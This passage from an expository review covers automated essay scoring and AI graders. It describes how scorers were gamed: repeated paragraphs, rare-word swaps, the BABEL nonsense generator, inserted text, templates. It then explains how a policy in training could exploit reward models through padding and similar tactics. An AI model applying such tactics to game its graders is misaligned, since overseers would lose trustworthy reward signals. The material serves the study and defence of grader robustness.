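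In 2000, Powers and colleagues warned that a strong correlation between human and machine marks might reflect "the sharing of largely irrelevant variation", and gave essay length as a possible example. They therefore looked for evidence outside the exam. Students who had taken the GRE writing test supplied their grades, a comparison of their writing with that of their peers, and two pieces of coursework, which trained readers marked.

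| Outside measure | One reader | Two readers | E-rater | One reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, marked by trained readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses that required much writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Student's comparison with peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The table shows how strongly the exam marks correlated with each outside measure. All the correlations are modest, partly because the outside measures were unreliable. E-rater's marks correlated less strongly with all three measures than even a single reader's did, although they correlated with the readers' marks at 0.74. Combining e-rater's marks with one reader's raised the correlations slightly, so e-rater's marks contained some information that the reader's lacked.

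Machine scores can also correlate more strongly than human marks with outside measures. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which scores from latent semantic analysis correlated at 0.81 with a short-answer test of the essay's topic, compared with 0.70 for human marks. That test measured knowledge of a subject, which a scorer that compares vocabulary is well suited to detecting.

### Differences between groups

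An engine can agree well with readers overall and still score one group too high. E-rater's marks are rescaled to have about the same average as the readers' marks on the essays used to set the scale. If a tenth of candidates get marks 0.60 standard deviations too high, the other nine-tenths need to be only about 0.07 standard deviations too low on average for the overall standardized mean difference (SMD) to be zero.

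*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012), a study by ETS researchers, compared e-rater's marks with human readers' marks across countries and ethnic groups. On the GRE essay that asks candidates to argue about an issue, e-rater marked test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than the readers did. The standardised difference was 0.60, four times the threshold of 0.15. African American test takers, particularly men, got lower marks from e-rater than from readers.

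Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching might explain part of the Chinese result. Many coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise long passages to reproduce in the exam. A reader who recognises such a passage as slightly off topic may give it a low mark, but e-rater scores it well for grammar and structure. In his 2020 paper on e-rater, Perelman adds that the software misses many errors with articles such as "a" and "the", which he thinks may help native speakers of Mandarin. One study found that Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, detected only about 40% of these errors.

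For African Americans, he points instead to verb forms. E-rater is good at spotting non-standard ones, and he argues that it penalises varieties of English that mark tense differently. He also cites a study in which Criterion predicted course grades accurately for every group except African Americans.

No one has tested these explanations directly, and a gap between two raters cannot show which rater is wrong. Readers may, for example, be too harsh on prose that merely sounds memorised. The GRE at the time used e-rater only to check the human mark, so the gaps did not harm candidates' results. But if the coaching explanation is right, gaming was already showing up in ordinary exam data, though nobody would have seen it in the overall agreement figures.

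### What recent exam studies add

Texas has published the largest recent set of results. In spring 2024 its engine and human readers scored 9,690,388 answers on the state's reading and language arts tests. The engine alone scored about 72% of them. People scored the rest, including a random sample of about 10%.

In that sample, the engine's kappa on essays ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, well above the threshold. Exact agreement on the same marks was much lower, between 49% and 61%. The essay scales ran to 4 or 6 points, so the engine could often miss by one point without lowering kappa much.

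Texas also made the like-for-like comparison that the Hewlett study mostly lacked, by checking its engine against individual readers. The engine combines the results of two models, and Texas compared each one separately. On the mark for ideas, both models agreed with a reader better than the two readers agreed with each other, in all eight grades. Kappas ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 between readers and from 0.76 to 0.87 between a model and a reader. About 17% of these essays had also been used to build or check the engine, which may have raised the models' kappas slightly. Even so, Perelman's main objection no longer applies to ordinary essays by Texan students.

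The Texas Education Agency also checked results by sex, race, income and English proficiency. Every essay prompt met the agency's thresholds for every group, with average standardized mean differences (SMDs) no larger than 0.04.

The engine estimates how likely each of its marks is to match a reader's, and the state sends the essays with the least certain marks to human readers. On those essays, the engine's kappa fell to between 0.38 and 0.76. Readers also agreed with each other less on them, so part of the drop reflects essays that are hard for anyone to mark. Before calculating agreement, the agency also left out answers with a "condition code", which flags answers that mostly repeat themselves, copy the prompt, use unfamiliar vocabulary or get an oddly high score for their length. Leaving them out is reasonable for checking how well the engine applies the rubric, but it removes many of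 the answers most likely to expose a weakness.

Prompted language models have done worse on national exams, though both 2026 studies used models that are now well behind the best. The Estonian study covered 781 trial essays from the 9th grade and 764 from the 12th. The models marked each of nine criteria from 0 to 3 and explained their reasoning before each mark, so they were critique-based graders. On the 27-point total, GPT-4o had the smallest average error in the 9th grade, at 2.66 points. In the 12th grade, GPT-4.1's totals were on average 4.68 points too high, against a readers' average of 13.9. Telling it not to be lenient reduced the excess only to 4.27 points.

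Between 36% and 68% of the models' total scores, depending on the model and grade, fell within the range of the human marks, although the researchers concluded that the models' marks "always" did. The range was also generous, because the researchers set it by adding up the lower of the two readers' marks on every criterion, then the higher, which usually gives a wider range than the readers' two totals. Older statistical models matched or beat the language models on the language criteria, although they had the advantage of being able to give fractional marks.

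*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) reports worse results from four open-weight models on 101 exam texts. One model, Mixtral, gave nearly every text a 3 on the five-point scale, like the engine with a kappa of 0. The best setup matched only 32.8% of final grades. Only one person had marked each text, so the study does not show how often a second reader would have given the same grade.

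That best setup had the model, Llama 3.3, reason in words before grading. With the same prompt but no reasoning, it matched 25.7% of grades. But kappa was lower with reasoning (0.23) than without it (0.40), which means that the reasoning model was right more often but further off when it was wrong. Kubesch and colleagues ran most setups only once. The percentages for the reasoning setup also all correspond to whole numbers out of 58, so it probably produced usable grades for only 58 of the texts. The result is too fragile to count for or against written reasoning, but it shows that the choice of statistic can decide which grader looks better.

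### Accuracy benchmarks for AI graders

Developers of AI graders usually validate them in a similar way. A typical benchmark gives two answers to each prompt, with one already labelled as better by people or by a program that can check the answers. The grader's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it prefers the better answer, and guessing gets 50%. For maths and code, this improves on essay scoring because the label can depend on whether an answer is correct rather than on a reader's taste. For open-ended requests, the label is another human or AI judgment, with the same blind spots that worried Powers and colleagues.

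Most benchmark answers come from people or models that were not trying to exploit the grader under test. Some benchmarks include trick answers, but their designers had to guess in advance what would work, whereas a policy in training finds out by trial. Suppose a grader wrongly gives top marks to one odd kind of answer, which a model normally writes once in a thousand answers. On a benchmark with the same mix, about two in a thousand answer pairs would contain one, so the flaw would lower accuracy by at most roughly 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. In a training run with 76,800 graded answers, like the small one by Lyu and colleagues, the policy would produce about 77 such answers even if it never learned from them. But the top marks teach it to write more of them, so they soon become common.

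A benchmark that mixes answers of very different quality can also make a grader look more accurate than it will be in training. Suppose a grader's scores correlate with true quality at 0.9 across a wide range of answers. In training, it mostly has to rank several answers by the same policy to the same prompt, which may be much more alike. If the standard deviation of their quality is only 0.3 times as large and the grader's random errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.53. Essay exams have a milder version of this problem, since even a weak scoring engine can distinguish a fluent page from two broken sentences.

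The Estonian researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 20 exam essays and then mark them, and it gave 19 of them full marks. Of the 764 students' essays, one human reader had given full marks to only seven and the other to only two. The machine-written essays may have deserved their scores, but no person marked them. The model's agreement with readers on students' essays cannot settle the question, because the students didn't write like GPT-4.1.

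Agreement on fixed answers is still worth measuring, since a grader that fails on ordinary work is unlikely to do better on work made to score well. But agreement alone is not enough. Researchers have found judges that had equal agreement but led to opposite results when used in training. Powers and colleagues had already called for research into the kinds of essays that e-rater overrates, and ETS later invited writers to try to fool it.

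## How essay scorers were gamed, and how test makers responded

Researchers who want to know how easily writers can fool a scoring engine have to collect misleading essays or make their own.

### An invitation to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 people to try to mislead e-rater, seven years before ETS began using the program on GRE essays. The group included students, linguistics professors and some ETS writing specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. The researchers asked them to write two essays on each of two GRE topics, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why it would do so. Two trained readers also scored the essays, without knowing what each writer was trying to do.

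Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, print the team's own summary of the results for the 63 essays:

| | Two readers | E-rater and a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark | 52% | 34% |
| Same mark or one point apart | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.37 to 0.42 |

The same team had found a correlation of 0.74 between e-rater's scores and readers' scores on ordinary GRE essays, so the attempts to mislead e-rater cut the correlation nearly in half.

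It was much easier to push e-rater's marks up than down. The writers expected 30 of the essays to get too high a mark, and e-rater scored 26 of them higher than the readers did. For six of the 26, the gap was only half a point, which could easily be chance. For the other 20 it was at least a point, including three essays with a gap of three points or more. Of the 24 essays meant to get too low a mark, only 10 did, and only six of those by a point or more.

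The winning entry repeated one paragraph 37 times, according to *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020). A subtler version repeated a paragraph but reworded its first sentence, changed a few key words and reordered the rest. Other writers rambled or missed the point in complex sentences full of relevant words. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that some essays got e-rater's top mark for simply agreeing with the argument they were supposed to analyse and reusing its key phrases. Essays with subtle transitions or many literary allusions got lower scores than they deserved.

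### Measuring what a tactic is worth

An expert's winning entry shows that a trick exists, but not how much an ordinary student would gain by it. Bejar and colleagues estimated that gain for rare words in 2014. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) summarises the experiment. To simulate a GRE candidate who memorises impressive synonyms and swaps them in during the test, Bejar's team replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays, chosen at random, with longer and rarer ones. E-rater's score did not change for 80% to 90% of the essays.

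This result is compatible with a small advantage for everyone who uses the trick. Swapping 5% of the words is a small change, which Perelman points out comes to ten words in a 200-word essay. The vocabulary feature that Cahill and colleagues list for e-rater also has "median" in its name, and swapping one word in twenty would hardly move a median. Rounding may hide some of the effect too. If the marks were whole numbers, a gain of 0.15 points on every essay would push about 15% of them up to the next mark and leave the rest unchanged.

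Higgins and Heilman (2014), again in Cahill and colleagues' account, turned this kind of simulation into a general method. A researcher uses a program to alter real answers as a student using a particular tactic would, then compares the engine's scores before and after. Higgins and Heilman lengthened answers, added words from the question, or added general academic vocabulary, and tested each tactic on three open-source engines that had done best in a competition on marking short answers. Some of these simple changes had a significant effect, but the effect differed greatly from engine to engine, and they concluded that nobody could estimate an engine's susceptibility from its design alone. We would expect this if the engines learn their weights from data, since two engines with the same features can weight them very differently.

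### BABEL

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates (Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard) built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language generator, or BABEL. They based it largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater. They met once a week and finished in four weeks, because the scoring engines were much less sophisticated than they had expected.

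A BABEL user types in one to three keywords and gets back an essay of about 500 words. A typical sentence is "The reply to this query is that snowfall is pugnaciously Libertarian." Nobody has published the exact method, but Cahill and colleagues report that BABEL relies on the Dada Engine, a program that produces random text from a grammar, which is a set of sentence patterns with slots and rules about which words can go in each slot. The patterns are easy to spot in the output. An essay on snow and holidays opens with the claim that vacation "has not, and in all likelihood never will be trite", and one of Perelman's essays about education uses the same phrase with "haphazard" in place of "trite". BABEL also varies the keywords, so "snow" becomes "snowfall" a few sentences later.

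Each ingredient matches something e-rater measures. The patterns keep the grammar mostly correct, or at least free of the errors e-rater detects. The slots hold long, rare words. Phrases such as "as I have learned in my philosophy class" make the text look like an argument with supporting examples.

BABEL's essays got high scores from all four engines the team could get access to: e-rater, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, LightSide, and EASE, from the online course provider edX. Perelman could not test Pearson's engine. The company had turned down a request on his behalf in 2012, saying he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

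For the GRE, Perelman paid to use ETS's practice website, where e-rater marks the essays, and submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays. In each pair, one essay argued for a position and the other analysed someone else's argument. All 38 essays scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored a 6. To make essays longer than BABEL normally produces, he generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together at random. Of the 16 essays that scored a 6, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit of 1,000.

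Perelman concludes that length matters to e-rater, which is clearly right given how e-rater calculates development. But we can't tell from his figures how much it matters, because he doesn't give the lengths of the other 22 essays. If most of those were also close to 1,000 words, length did not separate the 6s from the 4s and 5s. His more basic finding, that meaningless text scored at least a 4 every time, doesn't depend on the lengths.

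### A detector, and Perelman's answer to it

Cahill and colleagues, two of them at ETS, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 topics from three exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and raised no warning flags. The 2016 version had new features for grammaticality and coherence, and gave somewhat lower marks on most of the tasks. The marks did not change on a task that asks candidates to compare two sources. Perelman reads the published chart for that task as showing almost entirely 5s.

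The researchers then used e-rater's features to train a detector called a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each essay. For the genuine essays, they chose student work with a similar spread of e-rater scores, so the detector couldn't simply pick out essays with high scores. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays not used in training.

E-rater's features could contain all the information needed to recognise nonsense, and it could still give the essay a 5, because it adds up weighted features. If rarer words usually go with better essays, then even rarer words raise the mark further, however strange the vocabulary becomes. The detector could instead treat extremely rare vocabulary as a sign of nonsense. Cahill and colleagues compared BABEL and honest essays on each feature using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and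 1 when they can be separated completely. For vocabulary sophistication it was 1.00 on all five tasks. BABEL's words were so rare that this feature alone would have caught nearly every BABEL essay.

They also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to see whether it would flag honest candidates' work. Their abstract reports 76 flags, but their breakdown by task adds up to 90, with 76 from the source-comparison task alone. Either count is about one essay in 5,000. Human readers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 the lowest mark, and given one a 2. The flagged essay they print calls the test's reading section the "perusing" section, which looks like a synonym swap by someone who didn't know the word.

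A more general approach is to measure how closely an essay's words are related. Cahill and colleagues represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, learned from news articles, so that related words have similar lists. They measured an essay's cohesion as the average similarity across all pairs of its content words. On four tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive genuine ones. The measure was weakest on the source-comparison task, where the two groups overlapped considerably and e-rater was still giving nonsense its highest marks.

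Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam. Students can pad their essays, memorise long words and pair up redundant adjectives, but he thought the detector would almost certainly miss an essay that used only these tricks. He added that there were signs of such coaching long before e-rater. In the early 1980s, readers at Brooklyn College found a batch of placement essays in which the paragraphs used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order.

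The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that no student is likely to write text as incoherent as BABEL's, and that BABEL essays may be easier to identify than essays with some nonsense mixed in. Perelman is also right that flagging essays doesn't change the scoring formula, so it still rewards rare words and length in essays that stay within the normal human range. But he did not test his prediction by having students write such essays, and the synonym experiment suggests that a few rare words raise scores only slightly. We still don't know what happens when more than Bejar's 5% of words are changed but the essay isn't complete nonsense like BABEL's. ETS had human marks for the exam essays, so it could have counted how many unflagged ones e-rater marked far higher than the readers did. That count would have been better evidence about real gaming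 than the 90 flags are.

His argument that nobody can use the BABEL generator applies only to people in an exam room. A language model in training can write that kind of text as easily as any other.

### Warning flags and second readers

ETS calls its warning flags advisories. According to Perelman, they mark essays that repeat too much, are off topic, restate the question, are too short or too long, or contain structures the software can't parse. Wendler and Bridgeman report that some of the off-topic filters look for essays that share very little vocabulary with the question. ETS added the flags for repeated paragraphs because of the 2001 exercise. In an important exam, a flagged essay normally goes to a human reader. Cahill and colleagues suggest that on a practice website with no readers, e-rater could give it a 0.

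Other test makers use similar filters. Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor, as Cahill and colleagues describe it, looks for outliers using both fixed rules and statistics, and can be stricter when more depends on the result. In a framework by Yoon and colleagues, a filter can act at three stages: when the computer records the text, measures its features, or calculates the score. The BABEL detector uses the features, so it runs after they have been measured.

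A human reader can also protect the score without any flag, but how well depends on how the marks are combined. Under the rule that Wendler and Bridgeman describe for the GRE in 2014, e-rater's mark served only as a check on the reader's and never counted towards the score. If e-rater's rounded mark matched the reader's, the reader's mark stood. If not, a second reader marked the essay and the two human marks were averaged, with a third reader for larger disagreements. ETS's researchers had recommended this rule partly because simple averaging would have favoured candidates from mainland China, whose essays e-rater overrated. By March 2020, however, an ETS web page that Perelman quotes described a different rule, in which the final score was the average of the human and e-rater marks whenever they closely agreed.

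The difference between the checking and averaging rules matters most when gaming raises e-rater's score only slightly. Suppose any human reader would give a padded essay a 3, and e-rater gives it a 4. Under the checking rule, a second reader confirms the 3. Under the averaging rule, if one point counts as close agreement, the essay gets a 3.5 and keeps half of what it gained from padding. A BABEL essay, the kind that embarrassed ETS, might get a 1 from the reader and a 6 from e-rater. Under both rules, it would go to a second reader and end up with a 1.

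When a machine marks alone, as it does for most answers on the Texas state tests, only automated filters can catch gamed essays. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) notes that Ohio's public schools have also used machine scoring without human readers, and proposes using a detector to choose which essays people should read. Its detectors recognised manipulated essays with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. But if gaming is rare, most of the essays that such a detector flags can still be honest. Suppose that 100 essays in a batch of 100,000 are manipulated and that the detector is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 90 of the manipulated essays but also flag 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. This may still be worthwhile if a flag only means that a person reads the essay, but not if it means a penalty.

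Australia avoided the problem by not adopting automated scoring. Its governments had planned to have software mark the writing tasks in the national school tests by 2020, but they postponed the plan indefinitely after criticism from Perelman and others.

### Attacks on neural scorers

BABEL exploited features that people had designed and published. Neural scorers learn their own features, which makes it harder to write a generator from a list. *Calling Out Bluff* (Singla, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this also makes them harder to fool. The study used four neural scorers and the feature-based EASE, all trained on the ASAP essays from the Hewlett competition. The researchers altered up to 25% of the length of students' answers in ways that should lower any reader's mark. They inserted song lyrics, political speeches, Wikipedia sentences or false statements such as "Water is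 made of chlorine", deleted sentences, shuffled them, and broke the grammar. Students in West Bengal had reportedly put film lyrics into real exam answers.

When Singla and colleagues tried eight alterations on human readers, between 69% and 92% of the readers gave the altered answers a lower mark, with an average drop of about 30%. The automated scorers varied widely. Memory-Nets, which compares an answer with stored examples at each mark, raised the marks of about half of the answers with added text and lowered the other half. SkipFlow, which was designed to capture coherence, barely changed its marks. LSTM-MoT, a recurrent network that averages its outputs, lowered the marks of 91% of these answers, by an average of 27% of the scale.

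Singla and colleagues conclude that no published scorer is robust, which seems too sweeping given how LSTM-MoT behaved. But every test they ran made the answer worse, so a scorer could have done well by marking down anything unusual, without recognising bad writing.

They also compared insertions that left an answer's length unchanged with insertions that made it longer. Letting the answer grow raised the share of altered answers that got a higher mark by 12% when the text was added at the start and 7% when it was added at the end, but only about 2% when it was added in the middle.

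The BABEL essays produced the most striking differences. Singla and colleagues list each scorer's average mark for them on eight questions. Converted to percentages of the available range, where 0% is the lowest possible mark, they are:

| Scorer | Average over eight questions | Lowest question | Highest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 34% | 20% | 40% |
| LSTM-MoT | 45% | 30% | 57% |
| EASE | 65% | 30% | 80% |
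| Memory-Nets | 81% | 60% | 100% |
| BERT-based scorer | 92% | 87% | 97% |

The scorer built on BERT, the most advanced language network of the five, was the easiest to fool. Its designers had trained it to handle essays with shuffled paragraphs and essays on the wrong topic, but this evidently didn't prepare it for fluent nonsense with the right keywords. Singla and colleagues tried a similar remedy, retraining scorers on altered answers with suitably reduced marks, but the scorers improved only marginally.

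Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, went further and removed the student's writing altogether. They worked with short answers to questions on science and reading, where only the content should count. They generated 25,000 nonsense answers by 25 methods, from random letters to shuffled versions of correct answers, and counted how many the scorers rejected with a zero. They tried two scorers:

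| Scorer | Nonsense rejected | Agreement with human marks on real answers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model using short sequences of letters and words | 77% | 0.67 |
| Recurrent neural network | 53% | 0.77 |

The neural scorer matched human scores more closely, which is what benchmarks measure, but it was worse at rejecting gibberish. A test maker who chose between the two scorers based only on agreement with human scores would pick the one that is easier to fool.

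The string "nswvtnvakgxpm", from the title of Ding and colleagues' paper, got full marks from the statistical scorer on a chemistry question. It contains the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg", which are common in correct answers because they appear in words like "constant" and "investigation" and in the abbreviation for kilogram. Scorers use letter sequences so that a student who writes "bambboo" can still get credit for knowing what pandas eat. Ding and colleagues found that removing these features or training on nonsense answers made the statistical scorer more robust, but often made it less accurate on real answers. None of the countermeasures they tried solved the problem completely.

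### Templates in English tests

Students can't use BABEL in the exam, but they can memorise a template, which is a complete essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how candidates for the Pearson Test of English do this. One template that the researchers found online begins, "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge", and continues in the same grand style for more than 200 words, with a few grammatical mistakes. The candidate fills in the gaps and hopes that the software rewards the rest. The test can affect jobs, university places and residency, so candidates have strong reasons to try.

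Pearson's detector compares each answer with a list of known templates, allowing for small changes in wording. The templates are cut into smaller pieces so that it can also recognise mixtures. It then counts the words that match neither a template nor the question, and a random forest uses the counts and percentages to decide whether the answer relies heavily on templates. In a test on 106 answers, it flagged 32 of the 55 that human experts had labelled as heavily templated, and none of the other 51. Pearson set the threshold high to avoid accusing anyone unfairly, and accepted that the detector would miss many templates. With only 51 answers that experts had not labelled as heavily templated, the test would show no false accusations about 7% of the time even if the true rate were 5%.

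Human readers help less with templates than with BABEL. They often give a candidate the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognise it only after seeing the same sentences several times. In a separate set of 4,000 answers, two readers agreed 77% of the time on whether an answer was templated, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.45.

The candidates also adapted. After Pearson released its first detector, the share of answers it flagged fell steadily. The researchers read recent answers and social media, and confirmed that influencers and forums were reporting that the "algorithm had changed" and had moved on to new templates. Each update raised the detection rate, which then fell again. Pearson now searches for new templates online and in the answers themselves. Samant and colleagues compare this to the contest between spammers and spam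 filters.

They see one encouraging change, which is that more online advice now tells candidates that a template alone is not enough, and that they need to address the question, put more than single words in the gaps and avoid mistakes. Candidates who follow this advice will be doing more of what the test is supposed to measure. However, the evidence is a general impression of online videos, and Pearson has removed the percentages and dates from its chart of detection rates.

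### Tactics that work on more than one kind of scorer

Using the right topic words has worked against almost every scorer design. It helped the writers who stumped e-rater in 2001, and it was one of the tactics that Higgins and Heilman simulated. Both of Ding and colleagues' scorers accepted more nonsense when its words came from students' answers to the same question than when they came from general English. The tactic probably works because scorers are trained on honest answers, in which topic words usually accompany knowledge of the topic.

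Many scorers also give too little weight to the order of words and sentences. Perelman's longest essays got top marks with their paragraphs shuffled together. One of Ding and colleagues' scorers accepted up to 60% of answers made by shuffling the words of correct ones. EASE, SkipFlow and Memory-Nets gave higher scores to more than half of the answers after Singla and colleagues shuffled their sentences, broke their grammar or swapped in poorly chosen synonyms. This makes it easier to get credit for vocabulary without making an argument.

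Memorised prose is harder to deal with because much of it is good English, and no measure of grammar or vocabulary can distinguish it from original writing of the same quality. If the coaching explanation is right, e-rater overrated memorised prose on the GRE. Pearson needs a constantly updated list of templates to find it.

Repetition has not lasted as well as other ways of gaming essay scorers, perhaps because a program can easily detect it. Ravindran and Choi had reported that duplicating an answer raised its score. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* found that, with a scorer based on a language model, duplicating the whole answer lowered the score by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Extra text raised the score only when it contained new and meaningful information.

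## How scalar and critique-based graders work

Essay scorers usually learn from marks. Most scalar graders in AI training learn from comparisons, in which a person or a stronger model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Critique-based graders can learn from the same comparisons.

### From two answers to one number

A developer builds a scalar grader from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses the list to predict the next word. The developer replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number, the score, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the score as r = zᵀW, where z is the list and W holds a weight for each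 number in it. The score is therefore a weighted sum of features, as in e-rater, but the network learns its own features, usually thousands of them.

Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting which of two rivals will win:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the grader gives answer A a score of 2.1 and answer B a score of 1.4. The gap is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the grader predicts that people would prefer A 67% of the time. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make this loss smaller:

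loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.40, if the person preferred A, and −log 0.33, or about 1.10, if they preferred B. Each pair adjusts the two scores in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.33 if the person chose A and 0.67 if they chose B. For a pair that the grader already ranks correctly by four points, it is only 0.02. Pairs that the grader ranks the wrong way round get the largest adjustments, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide* states that pairs with similar scores do.

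Only the gap between the two scores matters. Adding 100 to both, to get 102.1 and 101.4, would leave the prediction and the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself, unlike a 4 on e-rater's six-point scale. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each score.

### How length gets into the score

A network that reads a whole answer can easily encode its length in z, even though none of the numbers in z is labeled "length". If longer answers win more often in the training data, a positive weight on that information lowers the loss, just as length received a weight in e-rater's regression.

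To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that the two answers in a pair always differ by 100 words, and that people pick the longer one 60% of the time when the content is equally good. The loss is then lowest when 100 extra words add log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, to the score. If answer A above is 100 words longer than B, length accounts for 0.41 of the 0.7 gap in their scores, and without it the predicted preference for A would fall from 67% to 57%. A policy that pads an answer with 200 words would raise its score by about 0.81, and the grader would predict that people prefer the padded version to the original 69% of the time. A real network might not extend the pattern in a straight line, but nothing in the loss prevents it.

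The same formula can describe human votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They added the differences in length, formatting and language between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model, with a coefficient for each feature. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, or a 52% chance instead of 50% in an otherwise even contest. The odds were 11.0% higher for bold text and 16.8% higher for varied vocabulary. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that a longer answer may also be more complete, so the length coefficient does not measure bias alone. These effects have little influence on a single vote, but a grader can learn them from thousands of votes, and a policy can then exploit them in every answer.

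Researchers can use this method on AI graders too. *Skewed Score* (2025) fits a regression to graders' choices between two answers and estimates how strongly each grader responds to the difference in length. A simpler check is to compare a grader's accuracy on test pairs where the preferred answer is longer with its accuracy on the rest. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a length-biased grader does well when the preferred answer is longer, because it only has to pick the longer answer. The bias shows up as lower accuracy on the other pairs.

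### Graders that write before they score

A scalar grader has to judge an answer in one pass through the network. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that this limits the grader, because it has to do all its reasoning implicitly. A critique-based grader writes its assessment word by word, and each word can depend on all the words before it.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example in which this mattered. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes three streaming services at $10 each, two of them with a 20% discount for bundling. The solution being graded priced the two bundled services at $8 together instead of $8 each, so it put his saving at $42 instead of $34. A scalar grader scored this solution 0.999 out of 1 for correctness. The critique-based grader recalculated the price of the bundle, found the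 mismatch and gave 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their method, and the contrast is not always so great. For another wrong solution, to a harder problem, the scalar grader gave 0.827 and the critique-based grader gave 0.438.

Developers have found several ways to derive a score from a written critique. Ankner and colleagues kept the scalar output but computed it from the critique as well as the prompt and the answer. *MuseCritic* (2026) applies this design to songs, writing an aesthetic critique before scoring several aspects of the music.

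Zhang and colleagues' grader writes a critique and then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes", so it needs no separate output for the score. They normally had it write 32 critiques of each solution and averaged the 32 probabilities. Averaging would not help a plain scalar grader, which gives the same solution the same score every time.

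*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a grader developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek that also writes its own criteria. For each request, it lists principles, critiques the answers against them and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It can repeat this up to 32 times, usually with different principles, and add up the scores.

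Having a judge write its own principles does not necessarily improve its verdicts. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with its own. It scored 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, but this figure is probably inflated because the selection relied on knowing the right answers. Repeated judgments can include bad critiques, so DeepSeek trained a separate scalar grader to decide which of them should count.

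Other judges read two answers together and name the better one. Liu and colleagues, who compared judges with and without reasoning, tried both this method and scoring each answer separately. In the pairwise version, they rewarded each of the policy's eight answers with its win rate against the other seven. This required at least 28 comparisons instead of eight separate scores, and training took roughly six times as long.

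### Teaching a grader to write critiques

Many critique-based graders start by imitating a stronger model. Ankner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, write critiques of answers, and trained smaller models to produce similar ones. They then had the smaller models write new critiques of the same answers and trained the scalar output on those. When they trained it on the large model's critiques instead, it did worse in use, where it had to rely on the smaller models' weaker critiques.

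Human critiques are scarce and often short, which limits their value as examples for a grader to imitate. *MM-RLHF* (2025) reports that training directly on annotators' concise notes brought no significant improvement, so it uses enhanced versions instead.

Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges in two stages. The judges first imitated both the reasoning and the scores of gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for getting close to its score:

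reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

The 81 is the square of the largest possible error on the 0-to-9 scale. If the gold score is 7, a judge that gives a 5 gets a reward of 0.95, and a judge that gives a 0 gets 0.40. A reply without a valid score gets −1. The second stage, reinforcement learning, mainly improved formatting. It cut the share of judges' replies with faults such as endless repetition from 5–10% after imitation alone to less than 1%.

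Whole-number scores create a difficulty in step 4 of the policy's training, because eight answers that all score 7 give the algorithm nothing to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore used the expected score:

expected score = Σ x · p(x)

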